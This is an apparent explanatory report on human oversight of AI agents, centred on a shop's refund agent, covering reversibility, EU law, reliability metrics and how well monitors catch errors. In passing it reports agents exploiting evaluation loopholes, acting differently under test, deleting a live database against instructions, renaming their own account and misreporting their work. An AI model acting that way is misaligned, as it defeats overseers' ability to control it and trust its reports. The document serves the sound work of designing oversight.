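IMDA reports that the change saved Dayos $121,000 a year in licensing costs, but gives no error rates for the tiers. The top tier also shows why Ghanem's fifth criterion matters. Dayos classes password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but withdrawing an intruder's access does not take back the files they have already copied. Someone impersonating an employee would choose these requests, and a biweekly audit might find the mistake long after the files were copied. Dayos's three questions don't cover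 who might want to deceive the agent, so a company that copies this scheme should add a question about that.

### Making an action reversible

Organisations can change an action's class by changing how the action works. In Ghanem's framework, an agent needs approval to isolate a live server, but if the company has automatic restoration and has tested it, the agent may go ahead within set limits. Testing is essential because a company that has never restored its backup doesn't know whether it can.

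The simplest method is to limit the agent to writing drafts. Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, has an agent write memos on the sources of customers' wealth, and people validate them before anyone relies on them. A bad draft wastes only the time it takes to reject it. However, a person still has to approve each draft, so this method saves writing time but doesn't take people out of execution.

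Holding ordinary refunds overnight would give the shop a reversal window, a period in which it can still undo the decision. On an average night, about 327 refunds, worth roughly $13,000 in total, would be waiting. The shop could cancel all of them if it discovered that the agent had misread the policy that afternoon.

But the window has to be longer than it takes to discover the error. Software can find a duplicate payment within minutes by comparing the queue with the payment records. The reuse of the kettle photograph can be discovered only when a second customer sends it, perhaps a week later. The overnight hold therefore makes duplicate payments reversible, but not payments made because of this kind of fraud. A window also does no good unless a person or program checks the queue while it is open.

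Systems usually handle deletion by moving a record to a recovery area and erasing it later. If an agent closes a customer's account by mistake, the shop then has, say, 30 days to restore it. The agent must not have permission to empty the recovery area or shorten the 30 days, or it could erase the record before the shop can restore it.

A spending limit makes a mistake smaller but doesn't make it reversible. Terminal 3, a company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the permitted limits. If the agent pays the wrong employee within the ceiling, the company still has to ask for the money back. A ceiling works well with a delay, because the ceiling limits how much can go wrong in a day and the delay leaves time to stop it.

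### Sorting the refunds

Ghanem's rule is awkward for the shop. The agent could only advise on claims that rest on a photograph, even for $40, because they combine a weak check with high exposure. Returned goods are easier to check because a warehouse scan confirms that the kettle came back.

The shop can improve the position of photograph claims. Software can compare each picture with those from earlier claims, and the shop can limit every customer to one refund a year without a return. A determined fraudster could still alter the picture or open a second account, but could no longer repeat the trick cheaply. Whether that is enough is a judgement for the operations director, who answers for the losses. Suppose the director accepts it and adds the overnight hold. The classes might then look like this:

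| Action | What decides its class | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Find the order and draft a proposal | Nothing leaves the shop | Agent alone |
| Pay an ordinary refund to the original card | Small, and the shop can cancel it until morning | Candidate for payment without approval; photograph claims tested separately |
| Refuse an ordinary refund | The shop can still pay, but only if the customer objects | Candidate, with a route to the clerk |
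| Pay or refuse a large refund | $800 at stake, and time for a proper review | Clerk approves |
| Pay to a different card or account | The request may itself be a sign of fraud | Clerk approves |
| Change the policy, the hold or the agent's limits | The change could weaken every other safeguard | Always a human decision |

Calling an action a "candidate" means only that the shop may go on to test whether the agent is predictable, whether monitoring works and whether the clerk adds anything. The refusals deserve as much attention as the payments, because the owners will eventually notice mistaken payments, but the accounts won't show that a customer gave up after a wrong refusal.

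### Where the law requires a person

Some decisions need a person no matter how well the agent performs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely.

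The list gives supervisors powers to intervene but no general duty to approve each decision. A supervisor on the loop could satisfy it if they can actually understand and override the system. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police, border and asylum work.

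These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published on 24 July took effect three days later and delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Refunds are not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not govern whether the shop keeps its clerk. Article 14 would generally cover an agent that ranks job applicants.

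The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies and can restrict execution further. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

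A company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "confirm". Guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final decision.

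Refusing a $40 refund is unlikely to affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. Banning someone from a shop on suspicion of fraud is more likely to, and sharing that suspicion with lenders would be more likely still. The shop should therefore treat such bans as a separate class of action from refunds, even if the agent bases both on the same records.

California's law of September 2026 targets firing decisions that AI makes alone. Like an action class, it singles out one kind of decision, and it leaves employers free to use software for many others.

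The US Department of Defense does not always require human approval, even for weapons. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement when deciding to deploy a weapon and setting the area and time in which it may operate. The directive also requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, and new tests after significant changes. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

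This approach differs sharply from a rule that puts reversibility first, since few actions are less reversible than firing a weapon. One reason is that a ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a missile, so an operator may have no time to decide. In such cases the directive relies on evidence and senior approval obtained beforehand. Its safety depends on how closely the tests resemble battle, and an enemy will try to create conditions the tests didn't cover.

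### Why require a person, and what a signature is worth

Accuracy is only one reason for such rules. A person who is about to lose a job may know something missing from the file, such as an illness that explains a month of poor results. A right to be heard lets them tell someone who can act on it. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that an agent can follow its objectives consistently and still produce results that people find inappropriate in the wider circumstances. He therefore makes contestability a condition of legitimate delegation. His argument concerns users who hand their own tasks to an agent, but it seems even stronger for an employee who never agreed to the arrangement.

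The other main reason is that someone should answer for the decision. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that a human in the loop can assign liability or preserve human dignity, apart from making the system more reliable. According to Ghanem, accountability also helps before the decision is made, because people take more care over decisions they expect to justify. Both reasons would apply just as strongly to a more accurate agent.

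But these reasons don't always require a person to approve the action beforehand. A named owner can answer for a system that acts alone, and a customer can contest a refused refund afterwards because the shop can still pay it. A dismissed worker, however, may have lost months of income or moved away by the time an appeal succeeds, so a hearing is worth much more before the dismissal.

Critics object that a legal requirement can produce signatures without judgement. If a manager signs 300 proposed dismissals in one afternoon, nobody has considered each worker's case, and the manager's name makes the decisions look more careful than they were. The objection is serious because automation bias makes such signatures likely.

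It is a better argument for checking the quality of the review than for abolishing it. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, and asking for written reasons in high-risk cases. A low override rate can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the agent is good, so it needs to be compared with the agent's known errors. Ghanem would not count a review as oversight if the reviewer lacks the competence or time for the task.

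Time is the easiest of these to calculate. At $1.50 per approval, a clerk who costs the shop $30 an hour has three minutes for each refund. That may be enough time to compare a delivery date with the policy, but it is far too little to read an employee's file and listen to their side.

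## Testing whether outcomes are predictable

Suppose the shop tries its agent on 200 old refund requests and it decides 190 correctly. That 95% success rate doesn't show whether the ten mistakes have anything in common, whether the agent would make them again, or whether the worst cost $40 or $800.

Two agents can have the same average failure rate even though only one is predictable enough to work without the clerk. One agent might fail whenever a customer returns only part of an order and get everything else right. The shop can send partial returns to the clerk and let this agent pay the other refunds. Another agent might fail on one request in twenty with no visible pattern, so the clerk would have to check every request to find the errors.

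### Four parts of predictability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries with strict safety rules. It divides an agent's reliability into four parts and measures them with twelve metrics. The paper uses the word "predictability" only for an agent's knowledge of its own limits, but a decision about the clerk depends on all four parts.

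| Part | Question | Test at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Submit the same request five times |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when the wording or conditions change? | Rephrase the request, or make the order database time out |
| Calibration | Does its stated confidence match how often it is right? | Count the correct decisions among those it calls 90% certain |
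| Bounded severity | How bad are its failures? | Work out the cost of each wrong decision and look at the worst |

To measure consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that approves a valid refund in all five runs scores 1, one that approves it in four scores 0.36, and one that approves it in three scores 0.04. An agent that wrongly refuses the refund all five times also scores 1 because it fails consistently, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

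Robustness is the agent's accuracy on messy requests divided by its accuracy on neatly written ones. If the agent decides 95% of neatly written requests correctly but only 76% of those with typos and abbreviations, it scores 76 ÷ 95, or 0.80.

An agent that reports 95% confidence in every decision and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clerk choose which decisions to check. That requires discrimination, which means higher confidence in correct decisions than in wrong ones. To measure discrimination, the researchers compare every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence. A result of 50% means that confidence is no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

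The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule and the average severity of those violations. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster, but the safety score is itself an average. In Princeton's *taubench airline* results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 0.97 for safety, although it broke a rule in about 5% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.63 out of 1. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) explains that this matters for agents in particular because most of their failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. The shop should therefore look at its worst cases one by one.

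The four parts can also affect each other. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that an agent may be consistent under ideal conditions but brittle once something changes, so it varies repetition, wording and technical faults together. The shop could do the same by submitting a rephrased request five times while the order database is slow.

### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds, cancellations and booking changes, so it more closely matches the refund desk.

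Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also rewrote the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, changed the format of dates and data fields, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was. A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The final version of the study added newer models, and according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

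The improvement in reliability looks small partly because of the scale. The tracker's lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 17% and a reliability of 0.69, while the highest-ranked has 75% and 0.87. Reliability has less room to rise because even the weakest agent copes well with failing tools. Measured as a share of the lowest-ranked agent's gap to a perfect score, the improvement is about 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less. The results for each part are more useful to the shop than the total.

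Consistency improved little. Scores for consistent outcomes range from 0.55 to 0.87, and the least accurate agent has one of the better scores, 0.80, presumably because it fails the same tasks every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to do a task. The agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. This can matter a great deal when one of the actions is a payment, since an agent might check a purchase before paying in one run and after paying in the next.

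Failing tools and changed data formats did little damage. Rephrased instructions hurt some models more, especially on GAIA. Customers word their requests differently, so the shop should test its agent on their original messages, not tidy summaries.

The results on confidence pose the biggest problem for plans to pass only doubtful cases to a person. On τ-bench, all the agents were severely overconfident, though the newer Claude models were modestly better. For most of the models, setting aside the decisions with the lowest confidence worked no better than setting aside decisions at random. It worked modestly better for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. When a correct decision by GPT-5.2 was compared with an incorrect one, the correct decision had the higher confidence only 57% of the time.

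The insurance approvals team described earlier sends low-confidence responses to experts. This works only if confidence scores separate right decisions from wrong ones, so a company that copies the scheme should first check whether its own scores do. Rabanser and colleagues tested only the confidence that agents reported after finishing a task. A separate model that reads the whole case might do better, at extra cost. Simple rules such as "pass anything above $40 to a person" don't depend on confidence.

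The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were minor. But wrong charges and refunds, the mistake the shop is worried about, remained the most common violation across all 15 models.

The shop can't use these figures to predict how reliable its own agent will be. The researchers used only one harness for each set of tasks, and Princeton had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 or any newer model when it published the final results. A model's consistency can also vary between kinds of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one set of tasks and 0.84 on the other. But the shop can copy the method, which requires only old requests, a few days and someone to judge the answers.

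Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety for an agent to meet before it moves from a trial to live work. They don't say what the levels should be, but they argue that the levels should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable when it acts without review.

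### How small error rates add up

High reliability is harder to reach on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of tasks with 20 steps (0.99^20). To complete 99% of them, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. If errors cluster in the same tasks, the agent completes more tasks. In the extreme case, it gets every step wrong in 1% of tasks and every step right in the others, so it completes 99% of tasks with the same success rate per step. If every error falls in a different task, it completes 80%. The figure of 82% is therefore close to the pessimistic end, and a company should, whenever it can, measure how often the agent completes whole tasks instead of multiplying step rates.

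Corrections would also help, but there is some evidence that agents miss chances to make them. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs. The error that led to failure typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own records contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. Because the researchers looked only at failed runs, they can't say how often agents notice and repair such errors in runs that succeed.

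An agent with a 90% chance of deciding each request correctly has only a 43% chance of getting eight separate requests right in a row. Running each request eight times can show whether the failures follow a pattern. If the agent gets 90% of the requests right all eight times, its failures are confined to the remaining tenth, and the shop may be able to find out what those requests have in common. If it gets only 43% of them right all eight times, any request might go wrong.

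Researchers use "pass^k" for the share of tasks that an agent completes in all k attempts. A more flattering measure, "pass@k", is the share it completes in at least one. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight independent attempts. That is enough for a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but the shop pays each refund only once. Anyone reading a vendor's results should check which measure they use.

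The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's figures from May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about three hours at 80%.

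Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the length of task a model can handle by at least four-fifths. METR relates task length to the chance of success with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Extending such a curve through these two points gives a task length of about 27 minutes at 95% and under four minutes at 99%. METR did not measure these last two figures, which are extrapolations, but they show why a model that can do two days of a programmer's work may still not be dependable enough for a three-minute job that nobody checks.

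METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure at a 50% success rate is a lower bound. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A June 2026 post covers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR doesn't regard the results as robust. The tasks come mostly from software work with clear success criteria, so the hours don't transfer to customer service. Newer models will probably have longer horizons at every success rate, but a company will still need to ask for the horizon at the rate its own task requires.

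### How many clean cases are enough

A shop that has seen no errors may still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n cases without an error, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The shop needs 3,000 cases without an error to show that errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000. How long it takes to collect them depends on the size of the refund.

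| | Ordinary refunds | Large refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per month | 9,800 | 200 |
| Time to collect 3,000 cases | About nine days | Fifteen months |
| Highest error rate a clean month leaves possible | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| Wrong decisions per month at that rate | About 3 | 3 |
| Monthly cost at that rate | About $120 | $2,400 |

A month with no errors rules out more than about three errors a month in either class of refund, but three errors cost twenty times as much when the refunds are large. The shop has the least evidence about the refunds where mistakes cost the most, a common problem because organisations tend to make their most consequential decisions less often than routine ones.

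After a single error, the shop would need more cases to support the same claim. With one mistake in n cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so the shop would need about 4,700 large refunds, or almost two years' worth.

The rule works only if someone can recognise a wrong decision and the cases are different from each other. If the person checking notices only half of the wrong decisions, the shop needs 6,000 apparently clean cases. Running 600 requests five times each is a good test of consistency, but it doesn't amount to 3,000 cases, because the test will never include an odd request that isn't among the 600.

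The Princeton tests have this limitation too. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 airline tasks, and a model that committed no serious violation in any of them could still commit one in about 11% of similar tasks.

The shop can speed up the test by running the agent on old cases. If it has kept records of 3,000 large refunds, the agent can work through them in an afternoon. But the test grades the agent against the clerk's decisions, so if a fraudster fooled the clerk, it will count the agent's payment to the same fraudster as correct. The agent also can't ask an old customer for a missing receipt. Letting the agent decide new cases while the clerk's decision still takes effect (shadow running) solves the receipt problem, but only 200 large refunds arrive each month.

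Staff can also invent difficult requests to find weaknesses, including rare problems that a shop might otherwise wait a long time to see. These tests don't show how often the problems will occur, because nobody knows how common such requests are among real customers. It makes sense to keep the results separate and apply the rule of three only to a fair sample of real requests.

### Why good results may not carry over

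All of this depends on next month's requests resembling the ones in the test. After Christmas, the shop may receive many more gifts without receipts. A courier may start using the delivery date field to record the day it collected the parcel. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents coped well with changed formats, but didn't test larger changes such as a reorganised database. They recommend repeating tests at regular intervals.

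Fraud also breaks the assumption, because an agent could decide 3,000 honest requests correctly and still accept the same edited photograph every time. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, so even an excellent score on their metrics would not show that an agent resists fraud. The shop should have someone try to cheat the agent, to find out whether any trick works and how much money it could extract before somebody notices.

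A new model version can make earlier evidence obsolete. Rabanser and colleagues warn that each update can change an agent's reliability in ways that can't be seen from its accuracy, and that even small changes to the instructions can affect its behaviour. The shop needs to know which version it is using and retest after an update. The statistical approach may therefore be unworkable for large refunds. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.7 less than five months later. A shop that needs fifteen months to collect its evidence could be three versions behind by the time it finishes, unless it can replay old cases on each new version.

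Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If an agent is more careful during tests, the measured error rate will be too low, and adding more test cases won't correct it. Tests built from real requests, with their original spelling and photographs, are harder to tell from live work than a request from "Test Customer 1" about "Product A".

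Princeton found several loopholes in its own set-up. In many cases, agents working on GAIA went straight to websites that hosted the answers. They also had access to a file containing the correct answer. Princeton closed both loopholes for the final version. An agent at the refund desk could get a similar advantage if the old case records it reads still contain the clerk's decision.

Errors in a test can also make an agent look worse. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because the other 24 had problems such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. An agent that confidently solves a task but is marked wrong because of a faulty key will seem overconfident. Their first formula for consistency also had a mistake, which four readers reported. It gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, whether the agent had succeeded in four runs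 out of five or in two. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that decisions about deployment can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. Before the shop acts on an error rate, someone should read the failed cases and a sample of the successful ones to check the labels.

### Limiting what the agent can do

An engineer might object that the shop is testing the wrong thing, because nobody can foresee everything a language model will write, but the shop can decide which outputs have an effect. Suppose the software around the agent accepts only three commands for an ordinary request: refund the price of the order, up to $40, to the original card; refuse; or pass the case to the clerk. Whatever the model writes, no payment can exceed $40 or go to a stranger's bank account. If the software also stops all payments once they reach $15,000 in a night, the shop knows,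 without running any tests, the most it can pay out that night.

This is a strong reply, and the Princeton results lend it some support. Reliability improved more on τ-bench, where agents have a fixed set of tools, than on GAIA, where they search the open web. Rephrasing the instructions also did less harm on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misunderstood request can cause only limited damage when few actions are available, whereas an agent on the open web may run an entirely different search. They acknowledge that the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, including difficulty, so the comparison can't prove that having fewer available actions explains the results.

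The approach works only if software enforces the limits, because a model may fail to follow instructions. The coding agent that deleted a live database had instructions not to. The limits also have to cover everything the agent's login allows, or the agent may find an action nobody thought of, as the one that renamed its own account did.

Narrow limits also send more work back to the clerk, who has to handle every exception the software blocks, such as a refund to a new card after the old one has expired. If the shop restricts the agent until nothing can go wrong, the clerk may still handle a large share of the work, including all the cases that take longest.

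The main difficulty is that an agent can be wrong while staying within its limits. The agents on τ-bench had a short list of tools and a written policy, but they still got amounts wrong more often than they broke any other rule. A cap on each payment limits the cost of one error but not the number of errors, so the shop still has to count them. No cap on payments protects a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses, because refusing is one of the three permitted commands.

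## Testing whether monitoring is reliable

The limits on the shop's agent still allow a wrong $40 refund, so the shop needs a monitor that catches such errors before they cost anything. Whether the monitor is a person, a fixed rule or a second model, the shop should ask four questions:

1. Does the monitor see the action?
2. Does it recognise the error?
3. Does it raise few enough false alarms?
4. Does it act within the reversal window, while someone can still undo the action?

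All four questions need good answers. A monitor that spots every wrong refund, but only after the payment has settled, doesn't prevent any of the shop's losses.

### What the monitor sees

People who supervise an agent often rely on the agent's own account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

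The refund agent could make the same kind of mistake by reporting that it had checked the warehouse scan when the scan had failed to load. A monitor could catch this by reading the warehouse and payment records directly, but would miss it if it read only the agent's summary.

The shop also has to decide which actions to send to the monitor. If it sends only payments, the monitor will miss every valid claim the agent refuses.

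Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which can reveal why the agent paid a doubtful claim. Reading it may become less useful, since OpenAI found in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor. Payment records don't depend on what the model writes about itself.

### Errors that the agent and the monitor share

Suppose the shop plants wrong refunds evenly among the real ones, and its monitor flags 60% of the planted ones. Suppose also that the agent gets 2% of ordinary refunds wrong. The shop can estimate that 40% of the agent's errors, or 0.8% of all refunds, will escape, but only if the monitor catches those errors at the same rate as the planted ones.

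Ghanem gives a formula for what happens otherwise. It goes back to a 1985 model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, who studied why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. For each case, let b be the chance that the agent gets it wrong and t the chance that the checker misses the error. If nothing else links the two, the chance that an error occurs and escapes in that case is b × t. The overall escape rate is the average of b × t over all cases, written E[bt]. The covariance of b and t, which measures whether they tend to be high in the same cases, is E[bt] − E[b]E[t]. Rearranging gives:

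escape rate = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The first term is the 0.8% that the shop expected. The second corrects for coincident failure, in which an agent and its checker fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

For example, half of the ordinary refunds might be easy to judge because the goods were returned, and the other half might be hard for both the agent and the monitor to judge because the only evidence is a photograph.

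| | Returned goods | Photograph only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate (b) | 0.5% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Monitor's miss rate (t) | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Errors that escape (b × t) | 0.05% | 2.45% | 1.25% |

In both groups, b and t differ from their averages in the same direction, b by 1.5 percentage points and t by 30. The covariance is therefore 1.5% × 30%, or 0.45%, which raises the escape rate from 0.8% to 1.25%. The monitor catches the remaining 0.75%, so it catches 37.5% of the agent's errors rather than 60%. About 122 of the 196 wrong decisions in a month escape, compared with the 78 the shop expected.

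Ghanem divides the actual escape rate by the expected one to get a coincident-failure ratio, here 1.25 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.6. A ratio of 1 means the agent and the monitor fail independently. A ratio below 1 is possible if the monitor is better at catching errors in the cases where the agent makes more of them. If the monitor in the example missed 70% of errors on returned goods and 10% on photographs, its average miss rate would still be 40%, but it would catch 82.5% of the agent's errors.

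The shop should therefore improve its monitor where the agent makes most of its mistakes. If the original monitor caught every mistake on returned goods, its catch rate would rise only from 37.5% to about 39%. Halving its misses on photographs would raise the catch rate to 68%.

A second language model may be a poor choice for that job. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running 23 models between them, wrote 48 programs to the same specification. The programs often failed together, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment he cites, voting among five programs achieved less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. Both experiments were reported in preprints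 and involved programming, so they don't measure how often two models would accept the same doctored photograph.

Buying the second model from another company doesn't guarantee independence either, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. A deterministic check, such as comparing the order number with the warehouse scan, doesn't share a model's weaknesses, but it covers only the errors someone designed it to find.

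The shop can measure the ratio during shadow running, when the clerk still decides every case. It lists the cases the agent got wrong, counts how many the monitor flagged, and compares that share with the result for planted errors. A month would supply nearly 200 of the agent's own errors, enough to tell a catch rate of 37.5% from one of 60%. The count will leave out errors that the clerk also misses. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes and reporting it separately for each type of error.

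### People as monitors

A person can also be wrong in the same cases as the agent. According to Ghanem, reviewers who read the agent's verdict before forming a view are no longer independent of it, so he would have them record their own judgement first.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people catch errors when nothing draws attention to them. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a defect in the other two. Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

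Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them had done some checking of their own:

| How far the checking got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
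| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect another way | 2 |

In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges, and the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Someone could rerun the supplied example many times without noticing the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero.

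A manager therefore can't tell how good a review is from how busy or confident the reviewer seems. Time spent is somewhat more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference is presumably time spent fixing the code.

The 39% is specific to these defects, since the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Some participants also said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Four of the six tasks contained an error, whereas the shop's agent is wrong once in fifty refunds, so a clerk who rarely finds anything may be less alert than these participants were. This is consistent with one result in the study, where people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came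 in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because the second group had only six people.

Reviewers might do better with a clearer display of the agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this after finding that people overlooked small errors in Magentic-UI's long logs. When participants asked the agent to compare ticket prices at an aquarium, in six of twelve attempts it made up an estimate for a youth price it couldn't find. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

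The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements of the task and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four in the old interface and four in the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer right answers with the new one.

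Participants did find errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271. But when they missed an error, their average confidence in their judgement was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, if a company asked its reviewers whether the new interface helped, they would probably say it did.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with boxes already ticked. Agents supervised by a person avoided more of these traps, but the supervisors' attention narrowed, their mental workload increased, and some traps still worked.

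Experienced users of coding agents seem to know that review has limits. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 respondents worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Eleven preferred that the agent check in at key milestones, which would give them fewer things to review and perhaps more time for each.

### How many alerts are real

A monitor could catch every error by flagging every refund, so a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Suppose the shop's monitor flags 1% of correct refunds. Of the 9,800 ordinary refunds in a month, 9,604 are correct, so the monitor raises about 96 false alarms. It also flags about 74 of the 196 errors, so only about 43% of its alerts are real.

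The clerk could still check these 170 alerts in less than nine hours a month, at three minutes each. But the clerk may get used to releasing the payments. If the clerk releases one in five of the real errors, the share of errors the shop prevents drops from 37.5% to 30%.

This problem gets worse as the agent improves. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.2% and the monitor stayed the same, the monitor would catch about seven errors a month and raise 98 false alarms, so only 7% of alerts would be real. The shop would lose much less money, but the clerk would have even less reason to take an alert seriously. The shop should recalculate the share of alerts that are real after each improvement to the agent, and may decide to make the monitor less sensitive.

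The consequences of a false alarm also matter. A clerk can clear a wrongly flagged refund for $1.50, and the customer may hardly notice. But if each false alarm shut down the whole refund desk, even one a week might be too many.

### Stopping the payment in time

If the shop sends refunds immediately and they settle before the clerk reads the alerts, the 74 errors the monitor catches still cost the shop $40 each. A 24-hour hold lets the clerk cancel those payments. It is also more dependable than the overnight hold, because a refund approved at 5 a.m. might go out at 8 a.m. under the overnight hold, before the clerk arrives.

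If software checks each refund within an hour of approval and the clerk reads alerts at 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., the clerk may not see an alert until 19 hours after the refund was approved. With a 24-hour hold on refunds, that leaves five hours to decide. But a refund approved at 4 p.m. on Friday will be sent at 4 p.m. on Saturday, and if the clerk doesn't work weekends, nobody will read the alert until Monday.

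The shop could have each alert freeze the payment until the clerk decides. An unread alert would then delay the payment, but the shop would lose no money. The 96 customers a month whose correct refunds set off false alarms would also have to wait, some of them all weekend.

The operations director's off-switch should also be timed. Ghanem recommends that organisations rehearse a halt and record how long it takes. If only one person has the password and they can't be reached, the agent will keep paying refunds until they can.

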